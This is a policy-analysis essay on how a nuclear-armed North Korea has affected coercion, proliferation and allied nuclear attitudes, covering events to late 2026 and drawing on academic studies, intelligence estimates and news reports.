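Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force to get it. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Because states sometimes made demands jointly, the episodes produced 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs, and its threat succeeded in ten of those 49.

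| Measure | Nuclear challengers | Non-nuclear challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% |
| The same estimate when the target had no nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between challengers with and without nuclear weapons after allowing for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that nuclear weapons help or hurt a challenger.

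They explain the result by arguing that a state cannot use a nuclear weapon to seize territory without destroying much of what it wants. It could threaten to punish the owner instead, but carrying out the threat would bring isolation and perhaps retaliation, and the territory is rarely worth that. North Korea was the target in one of the failed attempts at coercion. In 1968 it captured an American spy ship, the Pueblo, and American threats did not get the ship back, although the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and North Korea had none.

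Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Using an older database of international crises, he found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents won more often. He reasoned that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of war, and its opponent gives way first.

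Sechser and Fuhrmann test whether explicit threats work better for states that have nuclear weapons, while Kroenig tests whether the side with more of them does better in a crisis. They also disagree about what counts as a win. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the crises in the older database contain no coercive threat. The database records a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither superpower had threatened the other. Many studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for the United States, though Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the Americans had to fight.

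In an online debate that year, Kroenig replied that Sechser's data must be faulty, because some of the tests implied that weaker states were better at coercion than stronger ones. He also thought that criticizing nuclear threats as unbelievable missed the point, since strategists had spent fifty years working out how states could make them believable by letting the risk of war rise.

Weak states may do well in such data because they pick only the quarrels they expect to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for a similar bias among nuclear states, which might save their threats for the hardest cases. They found the reverse, with 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerning territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps still underrate this selection problem. When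 both sides could have stayed out of a crisis, those that enter it are already well matched in strength and commitment, so nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals.

Neither study suggests that Kim's weapons give him much leverage over Washington. They add little to his demands if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, and the United States has the advantage if Kroenig is right, because its arsenal is many times larger. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalyzed Kroenig's data in *Survivability Not Superiority*, and their results are somewhat more favorable to Kim. They found that having weapons able to survive an attack mattered more than having many, though they warned against drawing firm conclusions from so small a sample.

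*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023) finds that a state with a far smaller arsenal usually gives in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would threaten its existence. The crises that do occur between very unequal opponents therefore tend to involve a weaker side ready to take extreme risks. This suggests that Kim is unlikely to succeed in demanding an American withdrawal but would be very dangerous if he thought he was fighting for survival.

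Sechser and Fuhrmann's data end five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Statistics on explicit threats may also leave out concessions that a frightened government makes before anyone threatens it.

### What American intelligence expected

American intelligence agencies took the danger of coercion seriously. The Pentagon told Congress in a report covering events to the end of 2017 that North Korea wanted an ICBM partly to weaken American alliances by casting doubt on extended deterrence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD* (2018). The agencies gave a fuller judgement in a National Intelligence Estimate, a statement of their collective view, which they completed in January 2023 and released that June. The last estimates on North Korea made public before then dated from the 1980s or earlier, according to the Atlantic Council (2023).

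The National Intelligence Council's *North Korea* (2023) considers three ways Kim might use his arsenal through 2030. The council thought he would most likely pursue coercion, using threats, covert action and perhaps limited but deadly non-nuclear attacks to intimidate his neighbours and extract concessions. It thought he was much less likely to use force to seize territory and dominate the peninsula, as Jeffrey feared. That would become more likely if Kim thought he could overpower the South Korean army while keeping the Americans out and China on his side, or if he saw a crisis as his last chance. The council thought he was very unlikely to keep the weapons purely as a deterrent and give up coercion.

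The estimate supports McMaster on Kim's intentions more than Rice's supporters usually admit. But it predicts what Kim will try, while Sechser and Fuhrmann studied whether such attempts succeed, so both could be right. The analysts acknowledged that Kim had so far relied mostly on nonlethal measures. They thought he would probably use nuclear weapons only if he believed that his regime was in danger and that he could not achieve his aims by other means.

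An analyst could expect North Korea to become more coercive and still oppose attacking it. Patrick Cronin, a contributor to Jackson, Haynes and colleagues' *Are There any Good Choices When it Comes to North Korea?*, warned in early 2018 that new weapons might encourage Kim to rely more on brinkmanship. He supported Trump's sanctions campaign but thought a preventive attack would be much worse than living with a nuclear North Korea for a while longer.

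### The Washington Declaration

By 2023 many South Koreans shared de Gaulle's doubt, and some wanted a bomb of their own. President Joe Biden and Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, responded that April with the Washington Declaration, which set up a Nuclear Consultative Group where officials from both countries discuss plans for nuclear war in Korea. Biden promised to make every effort to consult Seoul before using nuclear weapons on the peninsula and to send American strategic forces there more often. Yoon reaffirmed that South Korea would stay within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July an American submarine armed with nuclear missiles visited Busan, the first such visit in about four decades.

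This was much milder than what Jeffrey had proposed. South Korea got more information and more visible support, but its safety still depended on the American president, who kept sole authority over the weapons. None returned to South Korean soil, and a submarine that visits Busan and leaves does not create the same danger as NATO's front-line weapons, which an invading army could have overrun.

The declaration is evidence that Kim's missiles had made an ally doubt the American promise to defend it, as the decoupling argument predicts. It is also evidence that such doubts may draw allies closer together, because the two governments responded by planning together more closely than before.

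### Giving up unification

Kim then abandoned the policy on which Jeffrey had based much of his case. At a party meeting at the end of December 2023, he said the two Koreas were now hostile states at war, no longer one divided people. In January 2024 he told his parliament to remove peaceful reunification from the constitution and name the South as the North's principal enemy. He closed the agencies that dealt with Seoul. A reunification monument in Pyongyang that he had called an eyesore soon disappeared from satellite images.

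In the same speech he said that if war came, North Korea should occupy all of the South and annex it. He also said he would not start a war unless his enemies provoked one. A pessimist can point out that using nuclear weapons is easier to justify against a foreign enemy than against fellow Koreans. CSIS's *North Korea* still treats dominating the South as Kim's main security aim.

Kim's conduct fits a defensive motive better than a plan to conquer the South. North Koreans who watch South Korean television dramas can see that the South is far richer, so any talk of one nation invites them to ask which half should absorb the other. Kim had already made watching such programmes a serious crime. His soldiers have also blown up roads leading south, which an army planning to invade soon would not do. Kim may still hope to conquer the South someday, but this evidence makes it harder to treat unification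 as the obvious reason for the ICBMs.

### What Kim has gained

McMaster predicted that North Korea would obtain payoffs, as it had before. But the largest known payments from Seoul came before the North had tested a nuclear weapon. In 2003 a South Korean special prosecutor found that the Hyundai group had secretly sent the North about $500 million around the time of the 2000 inter-Korean summit, including $100 million on the government's behalf. The weapons later cost the North money when the South closed the joint factory park at Kaesong in February 2016, after the North's fourth nuclear test and a rocket launch. The park had brought the North about $120 million the year before.

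South Korean policy has also changed more with elections than with the size of Kim's arsenal. Moon Jae-in sought reconciliation. Yoon, who took office in 2022, expanded military exercises and suspended an agreement to reduce tension along the border, although Kim had more weapons by then. If fear of those weapons had determined South Korea's policy, Yoon would probably have been more accommodating than Moon. Lee Jae Myung succeeded Yoon in June 2025 and switched off the border loudspeakers within days.

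Lee has offered the North a lot. He proposed that it disarm in stages (Bahk 2026, *President reaffirms phased approach toward NK denuclearization*), and in September he called for mutual respect and restored communications (Park 2026, *Lee outlines three-part vision for ‘peaceful coexistence’ with North Korea at UN*). His unification ministry also said it would stop putting denuclearisation first. He kept seeking dialogue after the September mine blast, while pressing for South Korea to take wartime command of its own forces from the Americans (Yi 2026, *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*).

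Lee's accommodation of North Korea has limits. Hwang (2026), in *Why Lee is keeping North Korea’s ‘enemy’ label despite his peace push*, wrote that Lee's first defence white paper would still call the North's regime and military enemies. On 23 November, having made no progress with Pyongyang, Lee nominated new foreign and unification ministers and a new spy chief. Kim has mostly refused to talk to him. If the weapons let Kim coerce South Korea, he would presumably have gained something from a president so willing to deal with him.

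Kim has gained more from Washington. In August 2026 Trump, who wanted another summit, ordered a reduction in the main annual exercise with South Korea, and the allies ended it six days early. *Trump wants another Kim summit, but 3 hurdles stand in way* (Bahk, 2026) reported that Kim Yo Jong mocked Seoul for its "pathetic predicament" and that the North then fired about ten short-range missiles. A few days later the State Department omitted North Korean denuclearisation from its account of a call between the allies' foreign ministers, according to *North Korea denuclearization missing from US readout* (Park, 2026). An American official said that policy had not changed (*US official says 'no change' in US policy toward N. Korea*, The Korea Times, 2026), but Trump had declined to say whether denuclearisation was still his goal. Sean King, a consultant on Asia, told Bahk that Trump had "all but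 accepted" North Korea as a nuclear weapons state.

These events are the best evidence for the prevention side, since an American president overrode an ally's military plans to please the leader who threatens that ally. But there is little sign that Trump did so because he feared a North Korean strike on Seattle. He had called the exercises provocative and expensive in 2018, and had complained about the cost of defending South Korea long before North Korea had an ICBM. *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Victor Cha, a former White House official, who said Trump wanted a legacy and a Nobel Peace Prize. Kim did gain from his weapons, because they made him worth courting, but that gain did not come from a threat.

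Kim has not achieved his other goals. United Nations sanctions are still in force, though Russia and China do much less to apply them. American troops remain in South Korea. The Korea Daily's *Kim Jong-un has ‘no intention’ of negotiating away nukes* (2025) reported that American intelligence that year listed a smaller American presence among Kim's aims. Washington has not formally recognised North Korea as a nuclear state, and in early November 2026 it joined Seoul and Tokyo in another pledge to pursue denuclearisation. Kim Yo Jong denounced the pledge.

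### Protection without concessions

Nuclear weapons are better suited to protecting a regime than to winning concessions from other states. Kim can credibly threaten to use them if an army marches on Pyongyang, because by then he would have little left to lose, but he can't credibly make the same threat to get a military exercise cancelled. Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue similarly in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that American advocates of a larger arsenal are wrong to expect weapons built for deterrence to extract political concessions.

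Nuclear weapons could still encourage Kim to launch smaller attacks if he thinks they will stop South Korea from hitting back hard. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which two sides that feel safe from all-out war may be more willing to fight limited ones. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Pakistan's weapons may have made the operation look safer, but it failed. India fought only on its own side of the line but recovered most of the ground, and Pakistan withdrew under American pressure.

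North Korea's record does not clearly support the intelligence estimate's prediction that Kim will reason this way. The attacks of 2010 came after its first two nuclear tests, but it had been just as violent before it had the bomb. In 1983 its agents killed 17 South Koreans, including four ministers, with a bomb in Rangoon, and in 1987 they blew up an airliner with 115 people on board. Neither attack led to military retaliation. The artillery facing Seoul and the treaty with China were already deterring North Korea's enemies, so it is hard to know how much protection the nuclear weapons have added.

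Kim is under little pressure to negotiate. He told his parliament in September 2025 that he would consider talks if Washington gave up on denuclearisation, and his trade with Russia and China has grown since then. If he needed concessions to survive, he would probably have accepted Trump's invitation in November 2026, but Trump left Asia without seeing him (Euronews, *North Korea leader highlights security after Trump talks no-show*, 2026). Days later, Kim toured plants that make material for bombs and called for more nuclear weapons (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026).

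## Has a nuclear North Korea spread nuclear weapons to others?

A growing arsenal gives Kim more to sell, and McMaster warned in 2017 that he would sell it. Nuclear weapons could also spread without a sale, if frightened neighbours built their own or governments elsewhere copied North Korea. These dangers need separate evidence, because a country could set off an arms race without exporting any plutonium.

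### What North Korea sold before 2017

Like McMaster, CIA director Mike Pompeo pointed to the regime's record, saying in September 2017 that the North Koreans "have a long history of being proliferators" (quoted in Salisbury, *Will North Korea sell its nuclear technology?*).

Pompeo was right about missiles. *Profiting From Proliferation?* (Salisbury and Dolzikova, 2023), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, cites an estimate that North Korea supplied more than 500 ballistic missiles to developing countries between 1987 and 2009, about 40 per cent of all those they received. North Korea had obtained Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt, learned to make them, and sold them to Iran, Syria, Libya, Yemen and others. In the 1990s it sold Iran and Pakistan the Nodong, a larger, longer-range missile.

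Nuclear exports were much rarer. Salisbury and Dolzikova know of only four public cases, none of which involved North Korea handing over a weapon or the material for one.

| Period | What North Korea supplied or offered | What the recipient still needed for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Help for Pakistan in making krytrons, switches that trigger a nuclear device | Little, since Pakistan's own programme was already far advanced |
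| Late 1990s to 2007 | Help for Syria in building a reactor | Fuel for the reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium |
| Early 2000s | Uranium gas for Libya | A working plant to enrich the uranium |
| 2016 | Lithium-6, which is useful in hydrogen bombs, advertised online | Almost everything, and no buyer is known |

The Libyan sale went through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear equipment. Libya apparently paid $2 million, about 40 times the market price, for 1.7 tonnes of gas and expected to receive 20 tonnes eventually. American analysts used contamination on the outside of the cylinders to trace them to North Korea's Yongbyon site.

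The most serious case was the Syrian reactor, which could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year if Israeli aircraft had not destroyed it in September 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran-North Korea-Syria Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Cooperation* (2016), American intelligence officials said in 2008 that they had only "low confidence" that the plutonium was for weapons. By 2013 the State Department was more confident that the reactor was at least meant to make plutonium, because it was not set up to generate power, stood far from any town and was ill-suited to research.

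North Korea began all three transfers before its first nuclear test in October 2006, so it did not need a tested bomb to become a nuclear exporter. It may even have exported to get one. In an earlier study that Salisbury and Dolzikova discuss, Pollack argued that the deals were partly barter. Pakistan had supplied centrifuge technology, the gas for Libya may have repaid Khan, and some Syrian plutonium might have ended up in North Korea. The evidence is thin, but if Pollack is right, Kim has less reason to make such deals than his father did, because North Korea now has the bomb.

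The Syrian case gives less assurance that North Korea would be punished for a transfer. President George W. Bush had warned after the 2006 test that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material. Israel then bombed the reactor in Syria, but no country attacked North Korea for helping to build it. In October 2008 Bush took North Korea off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism as part of a disarmament deal. A reactor without fuel was arguably neither a weapon nor nuclear material, so North Korea had not clearly done what Bush warned against. Rice's red line on transfers had the same gap, since it covered a finished weapon but not the equipment for making one.

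### Trade with Russia and Iran since 2017

North Korea's biggest customer since then has been Russia, which needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine. RUSI's *Evaluating Russian Support for North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* reports that North Korea sent 15 million artillery shells, hundreds of ballistic missiles and launch systems, and 16,000 soldiers. North Korea reportedly supplied half of Russia's artillery shells in 2025. Bruce Bechtol, who studies the North Korean arms trade, told the Miami Herald that the regime had earned about $20 billion from Russia in roughly 15 months. That estimate seems high for a country with an annual output of about $26 billion, but even a quarter of it would be far more than North Korea is known to have made from any nuclear deal.

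North Korea's arms sales to Russia confirm McMaster's point that the regime is willing to sell weapons. They have not spread nuclear weapons to another country, because Russia already has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. The greater nuclear risk is that Russia will pay for the arms with technology. The commander of American forces in Korea said in April 2025 that Russia was sharing more space, nuclear and missile technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026).

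Outsiders have found only hints of what this includes. 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North Korea’s Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026) examines the Ursa Major, a Russian cargo ship that sank off Spain in December 2024 on its way from St Petersburg to Vladivostok. The ship was reportedly carrying undeclared heavy containers, which may have held reactor parts for a North Korean submarine, but nobody has verified the cargo. In August 2025, North Korean geologists took courses in Russia that included finding and extracting uranium ore.

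Russian help with warhead designs is less likely. NCNK's *Comprehensive But Not Limitless* suggests that Moscow may fear its technology leaking through North Korea's smuggling networks, and that such help could push South Korea into building a bomb. Russia also has reason to distrust North Korea. In a 2023 Microsoft report that RUSI cites, 14 per cent of recorded North Korean cyber attacks on foreign defence industries hit targets in Russia, more than in any other country.

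Iran would be a more worrying customer, because it has no bomb and much stronger reasons to want one after the American and Israeli attacks of 2025 and 2026. North Korea and Iran have long worked together on missiles. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that they had resumed work on long-range ones, with North Korea sending critical parts. But in 2016 the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that they had traded nuclear technology, and none has emerged since.

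The recent allegations concern missiles and tunnels. In November 2026 an Emirati news site, citing anonymous sources, said that North Korean experts were helping Iran restore its underground missile bases. The Yeshiva World's *MISSILE REBUILD* repeated the claim, while the Israeli site Walla noted that Washington had not confirmed it. A former North Korean diplomat has alleged that Iran paid $25 million for tunnelling expertise, according to News1's *North Korea's Secret Tunnel Technology*. A country that expects air strikes can use tunnels to protect centrifuges as well as missiles. If the diplomat is right, North Korea may have helped Iran's nuclear programme survive without selling Iran nuclear technology.

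As of December 2026, North Korea is not publicly known to have given or sold anyone a nuclear weapon, plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Buyers still approach it for smaller weapons. Sokolin (2026), in *Bosnian arms dealer gets prison time*, reported that an American court had jailed a dealer for five years over a scheme to buy North Korean anti-aircraft missiles.

### Would anyone have noticed a sale?

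That record is reassuring only if outsiders would probably have discovered a sale, and their chances of doing so depend on what North Korea sold. A reactor is a large building that takes years to finish, and Salisbury and Dolzikova think intelligence agencies would almost certainly spot a new one. Syria had been building its reactor for years before American officials identified it in 2007, but commercial satellites have improved enormously since then, so a similar project would be much harder to hide.

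A country can build a centrifuge plant underground, and a seller can ship the parts in many small loads that look like ordinary industrial goods. Bomb material is even harder to detect because a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium or tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which would fit in the boot of a car. North Korea can also move goods by rail into Russia, whose veto in 2024 ended the work of the UN's sanctions monitors.

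Suppose that North Korea secretly sold bomb material in 2018 and that investigators had a 20 per cent chance of uncovering the sale each year. The chance that it would still be secret eight years later is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. If they had only a 5 per cent chance each year, the figure would be about 66 per cent. The Libyan sale was discovered only because Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 and let inspectors see the cylinders.

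A government that bought a finished weapon for protection would have a reason to reveal it, though, because a weapon can't deter enemies who don't know about it. If Iran had owned a North Korean warhead, it would surely have hinted at it while American and Israeli aircraft were bombing the country. Iran gave no such hint, which is better evidence against a warhead sale than anything satellites could provide. It is weaker evidence against a sale of uranium or plutonium, which Iran would still have had to make into a weapon.

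### Why a buyer and a seller might both hold back

All the experts whom Salisbury and Dolzikova interviewed on the question thought North Korea was highly unlikely to sell a complete warhead. Dennis Blair, then the US director of national intelligence, had explained why in 2009. North Korea needed its limited supply of bomb material for its own deterrent. It probably also feared that if somebody used the material in an attack and the Americans traced it to Pyongyang, the resulting war would end the regime.

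Blair added that a sale might become more appealing if North Korea's stockpile grew or if the country faced an extreme economic crisis. The stockpile has grown. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of about 50 assembled warheads and enough material for up to 90, so Kim could now sell enough material for a bomb with little effect on his arsenal. But he has not been desperate for money. He has had the Russian orders, and North Korean hackers allegedly stole $1.7 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, about what Iran was once rumoured to have paid for the Syrian reactor. If the Russian orders stopped, both of Blair's conditions might hold.

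Besides the risk of retaliation, if the United States seized a shipment of North Korean centrifuges or long-range missiles, it could learn how good Kim's own are. Salisbury and Dolzikova expect this worry to make him more reluctant to sell his best technology, even at a high price.

A buyer would also have reasons to hesitate. It could not test a single warhead without using it up, and North Korea has sold poor goods before, including a missile for Iran with serious technical faults. One or two bombs would not provide a secure second-strike capability, so an enemy that learned of the purchase might attack before the buyer had hidden them. There are also fewer likely buyers now that Qaddafi, who lost power in Libya in 2011, and Bashar al-Assad, who lost power in Syria in 2024, are gone. Iran remains the obvious candidate.

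In *What Lessons Will North Korea Take From the War Against Iran?*, Levkowitz considers whether Kim might sell Iran a bomb now. He thinks that Kim would welcome the money but that Trump's attack on Iran and capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, make the American response hard to predict. Kim could instead hint at a sale to bargain for sanctions relief. The unpredictability that Rice complained of in 2017 may therefore be helping to deter a transfer, though it could also lead Kim to think he will be attacked whatever he does.

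McMaster's prediction about sales was half right. North Korea has continued to sell weapons, on a scale few expected in 2017, but as far as anyone can tell it has not sold nuclear weapons or bomb material. Terrorists seem the least likely customers, because Kim could not control how they used a bomb and would be an obvious suspect if one went off.

### South Korea and the bomb

McMaster also worried that North Korea's neighbours would get nuclear weapons. As of December 2026, neither South Korea nor Japan has built one, and neither government says it intends to. There is also no public sign of a nuclear weapons programme in Taiwan or Vietnam, the other countries he named.

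South Korean voters are keener on nuclear weapons than their government is. Gallup Korea asked 1,001 adults on 25–27 August 2026 whether they agreed with calls for the country to have nuclear weapons. Kim Da-un (2026) reported for the news site iNews24 that 65 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed. Support was strongest among voters for the conservative opposition, at 78 per cent, but 60 per cent of supporters of President Lee's party also agreed. A month later, ntv's *Weniger Südkoreaner sind für Vereinigung mit Nordkorea* (2026) described a separate survey that also found a majority in favour of a national bomb.

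South Korean support for having the bomb was about as high before Kim could threaten American cities as it is now, which suggests that these figures are not a reaction to his missiles. Gallup Korea found 64 per cent support in February 2013, more than four years before the North first tested an ICBM, and 60 per cent in September 2017, just after the North's largest nuclear test. In the August 2026 poll, 70 per cent also thought South Korea's armed forces were stronger than the North's. Some respondents may want the bomb for prestige or independence, or because of China.

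The question also mentions no costs. South Korea depends on foreign trade and imports fuel for its nuclear power stations, so sanctions would hurt it far more than they hurt the North. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported that Seoul had repeatedly cited the threat of sanctions when saying it did not intend to build a bomb. The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) reported a survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed a South Korean bomb.

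American pressure has held back a South Korean nuclear weapons programme before. Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, secretly started one in the early 1970s after President Nixon withdrew a division of American troops. Washington made him cancel the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium. Park feared American abandonment three decades before North Korea had a bomb, which is a reason not to blame Kim for every South Korean doubt about America.

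Doubt about American protection has nevertheless become more respectable. In January 2023 President Yoon said publicly that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons, though he retreated within days and settled for the Washington Declaration that April. Kelly (2025), in *Original Version of My Foreign Affairs Essay on South Korean Nuclearization*, argues that Russian nuclear threats kept the United States from helping Ukraine fully, and expects North Korean threats to have the same effect in a second Korean war, especially under Trump. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States had neither a defence treaty with Ukraine nor troops stationed there. South Korea has both, but the protection they offer depends on a president who values them.

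The government has meanwhile chosen nuclear-powered submarines, which would carry conventional weapons. Lee and Trump agreed on the project at a summit in October 2025, and Seoul published a plan the following May. According to Sputnik, the plan calls for at least three boats of about 8,000 tonnes, with the first launch in the mid-2030s. They would run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb.

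The submarines could still bring South Korea closer to a nuclear weapon. Non-Proliferation Treaty rules let a country remove uranium from normal inspections while using it to power a submarine, and South Korea would be an early test of how inspectors handle that exception. If South Korea also learned to enrich uranium, it could make bomb material much faster once it decided to. A North Korean vice foreign minister attacked the project and Washington's support for it in a speech to the United Nations that September, according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026).

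People who would tolerate North Korea's weapons disagree about whether a South Korean bomb would be a disaster. Bandow thinks Washington should consider accepting one if diplomacy fails, because South Korea could then defend itself without putting American cities at risk. His proposal would solve the problem of decoupling by ending the American promise that causes it. The years before South Korea had a secure force would be dangerous, because Kim would have a reason to attack its programme, much as McMaster wanted to stop Kim's.

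### Japan's three principles

Japan's policy since the late 1960s has been not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. It has had the means to do otherwise. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium from its civilian programme, although most of it is stored in Britain and France.

The debate in 2026 is about Japan's ban on bringing in nuclear weapons. Before she took office, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted to revise it. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reported that she told parliament in October that Japan still upheld the principles but that there was room to discuss their wording in its security documents. By November the leading option was to keep all three principles but allow nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons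 entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026).

That would be a smaller change than it sounds. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to Katsuya Okada, who as foreign minister in 2010 told parliament that a government might have to let an American ship carrying nuclear weapons call at a Japanese port if the country's security depended on it. Takaichi's government was leaning towards making this official policy, with a decision due at the end of the year. The weapons would be American, so Japan would rely more on extended deterrence. Japan's planners are also concerned about China, which their 2022 strategy called the country's greatest strategic challenge.

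A South Korean bomb might change Japanese attitudes to nuclear weapons more than anything Kim has done. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports on an American survey suggesting that if either country went nuclear, support for doing the same could rise rapidly in the other. Both could therefore remain non-nuclear for decades and then seek nuclear weapons within a few years of each other.

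In the nine years since McMaster warned that North Korea's neighbours might decide they needed nuclear weapons, no new nuclear state has emerged among them. This does not prove him wrong, because he said only that they might, but living with North Korea's arsenal did not quickly lead to the spread he feared. South Korea and Japan have asked for more American protection and moved somewhat closer to nuclear technology or nuclear deployments, which is roughly what an advocate of deterrence would have recommended.

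### Copying North Korea

Governments far from Korea can learn from Kim's example without buying anything from him. Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, who both worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration, described this lesson in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* (2025), three months after the June 2025 war on Iran. They call Iran a hedger, a state that acquires the technology for a bomb but stops short of building one. Hedging brought Iran some benefits for years, including sanctions relief under the 2015 nuclear deal, but it did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing the country.

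North Korea used negotiations to gain time and hurried ahead with its weapons programme whenever they broke down. Narang and Vaddi conclude that a government tempted by the bomb will now decide not to wait, to assume that a great power will attack, and not to trust diplomacy. In their words, the lesson is to "be like Kim, not like Khamenei". They wrote this before the 2026 attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, and his death can only have strengthened the point. Kim's government had drawn a similar lesson from Libya. Bandow notes that after Qaddafi's fall in 2011 it said it would never make the mistake of giving up its programme.

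The advice is hard to follow because a state that starts building a bomb must survive the years before it has one. The artillery facing Seoul and the treaty with China protected North Korea during that time, but Iraq and Syria had nothing comparable. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) notes that Narang himself, writing with Nicholas Miller, has treated North Korea as an outlier that defies the usual theories of how nuclear weapons spread. If so, other governments may envy its success but be unable to repeat it.

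They could also draw the opposite lesson from Iran, that starting a nuclear programme gets a country bombed. This lesson would probably matter most to governments that have not started one. A government that already has centrifuges and faces enemies may think it safer to finish quickly. Narang and Vaddi themselves believe that Washington can still discourage new programmes. No country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea's first test in 2006.

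It is therefore too early to say whether tolerating a nuclear North Korea has encouraged other countries to seek the bomb. The claim is also hard to test, because a government copying Kim would hide it, and could also be learning from Ukraine, Libya and Iran. Much of the lesson that nuclear weapons prevent attack comes from the contrast between North Korea, which nobody attacked, and countries without the bomb that were attacked. Washington could have weakened that contrast either by attacking North Korea in 2017 or by not attacking Libya and Iran.

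## How have deterrence, sanctions and missile defence held up?

North Korea probably has more than twice as many nuclear warheads as when Rice wrote, and much better missiles to carry them. Besides the threat of annihilation, she wanted calmer language, stronger missile defences, tighter sanctions and negotiations. A growing arsenal makes most of these harder to achieve.

### How many warheads?

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated that North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. Independent estimates for 2017 ranged from about 10 to 25 warheads. SIPRI's warhead estimate has risen by ten in a year and doubled since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists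 gives similar numbers, but these are not independent confirmation because Kristensen and Korda produce them too.

Analysts cannot count the warheads, so they estimate how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the country has made and work out how many bombs that would allow. For uranium, the yearbook gives a range of 330 to 1,860 kg at the start of 2025, enough for 13 to 74 bombs at 25 kg each. Plutonium would add a smaller number. The range is wide because outsiders know of one enrichment plant, at Yongbyon, but not how many others there are or how well they run. A state photograph published with *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy* (Gong, 2026) showed Kim in June 2026 touring a new plant for bomb fuel, whose location North Korea did not disclose.

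Some estimates are much higher. A researcher at a South Korean state defence institute suggested in late 2025 that the North might already have up to 150 warheads. But forecasts have also been too high. The RAND Corporation and South Korea's Asan Institute warned in 2021 that the North could have 200 by 2027, more than three times SIPRI's current figure. Estimates from different sources are also hard to compare. Setting the American intelligence figure of up to 60 for 2017 beside SIPRI's current one would wrongly suggest that the arsenal had not grown.

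As the arsenal grows, it also becomes harder to destroy in a surprise attack. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each warhead would have a 36 per cent chance of destroying all of them if there were 20, but less than 5 per cent if there were 60.

### Tested weapons and parade weapons

North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017, so all its progress since then has been in making bomb material and missiles. It displays some weapons years before they work.

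| Weapon | What North Korea has tested | What it has yet to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuel ICBMs (Hwasong-15 and -17) | Several flights, almost straight up | A full-range flight with a warhead that survives re-entry |
| Solid-fuel ICBMs (Hwasong-18 and -19) | Three flights in 2023 and one in October 2024, also almost straight up | The same |
| Hwasong-20, a larger solid-fuel ICBM | Motors, on the ground | A flight, as of April 2026 |
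| Several warheads on one missile | Some components, in June 2024; Seoul called the test a failure | A working system |
| Short-range nuclear missiles | Many flights of the missiles | An explosion of the small warhead that Kim displayed in 2023 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | Flights of at least two types | A missile in service and a finished nuclear-powered submarine |

North Korea fired its ICBMs almost straight up so that they would not cross Japan. Shephard Media's *North Korea launches first ICBM since 2017* reported that the one launched in March 2022 climbed more than 6,200 km but landed only 1,090 km away. Such a flight shows that the missile is powerful enough to reach any American city, but not that a warhead would survive the different heat and stress of re-entry on a normal path. Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that North Korea has an operational nuclear warhead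 for an ICBM. But a president could not assume that it lacks one, and McMaster's point about not betting an American city also applies.

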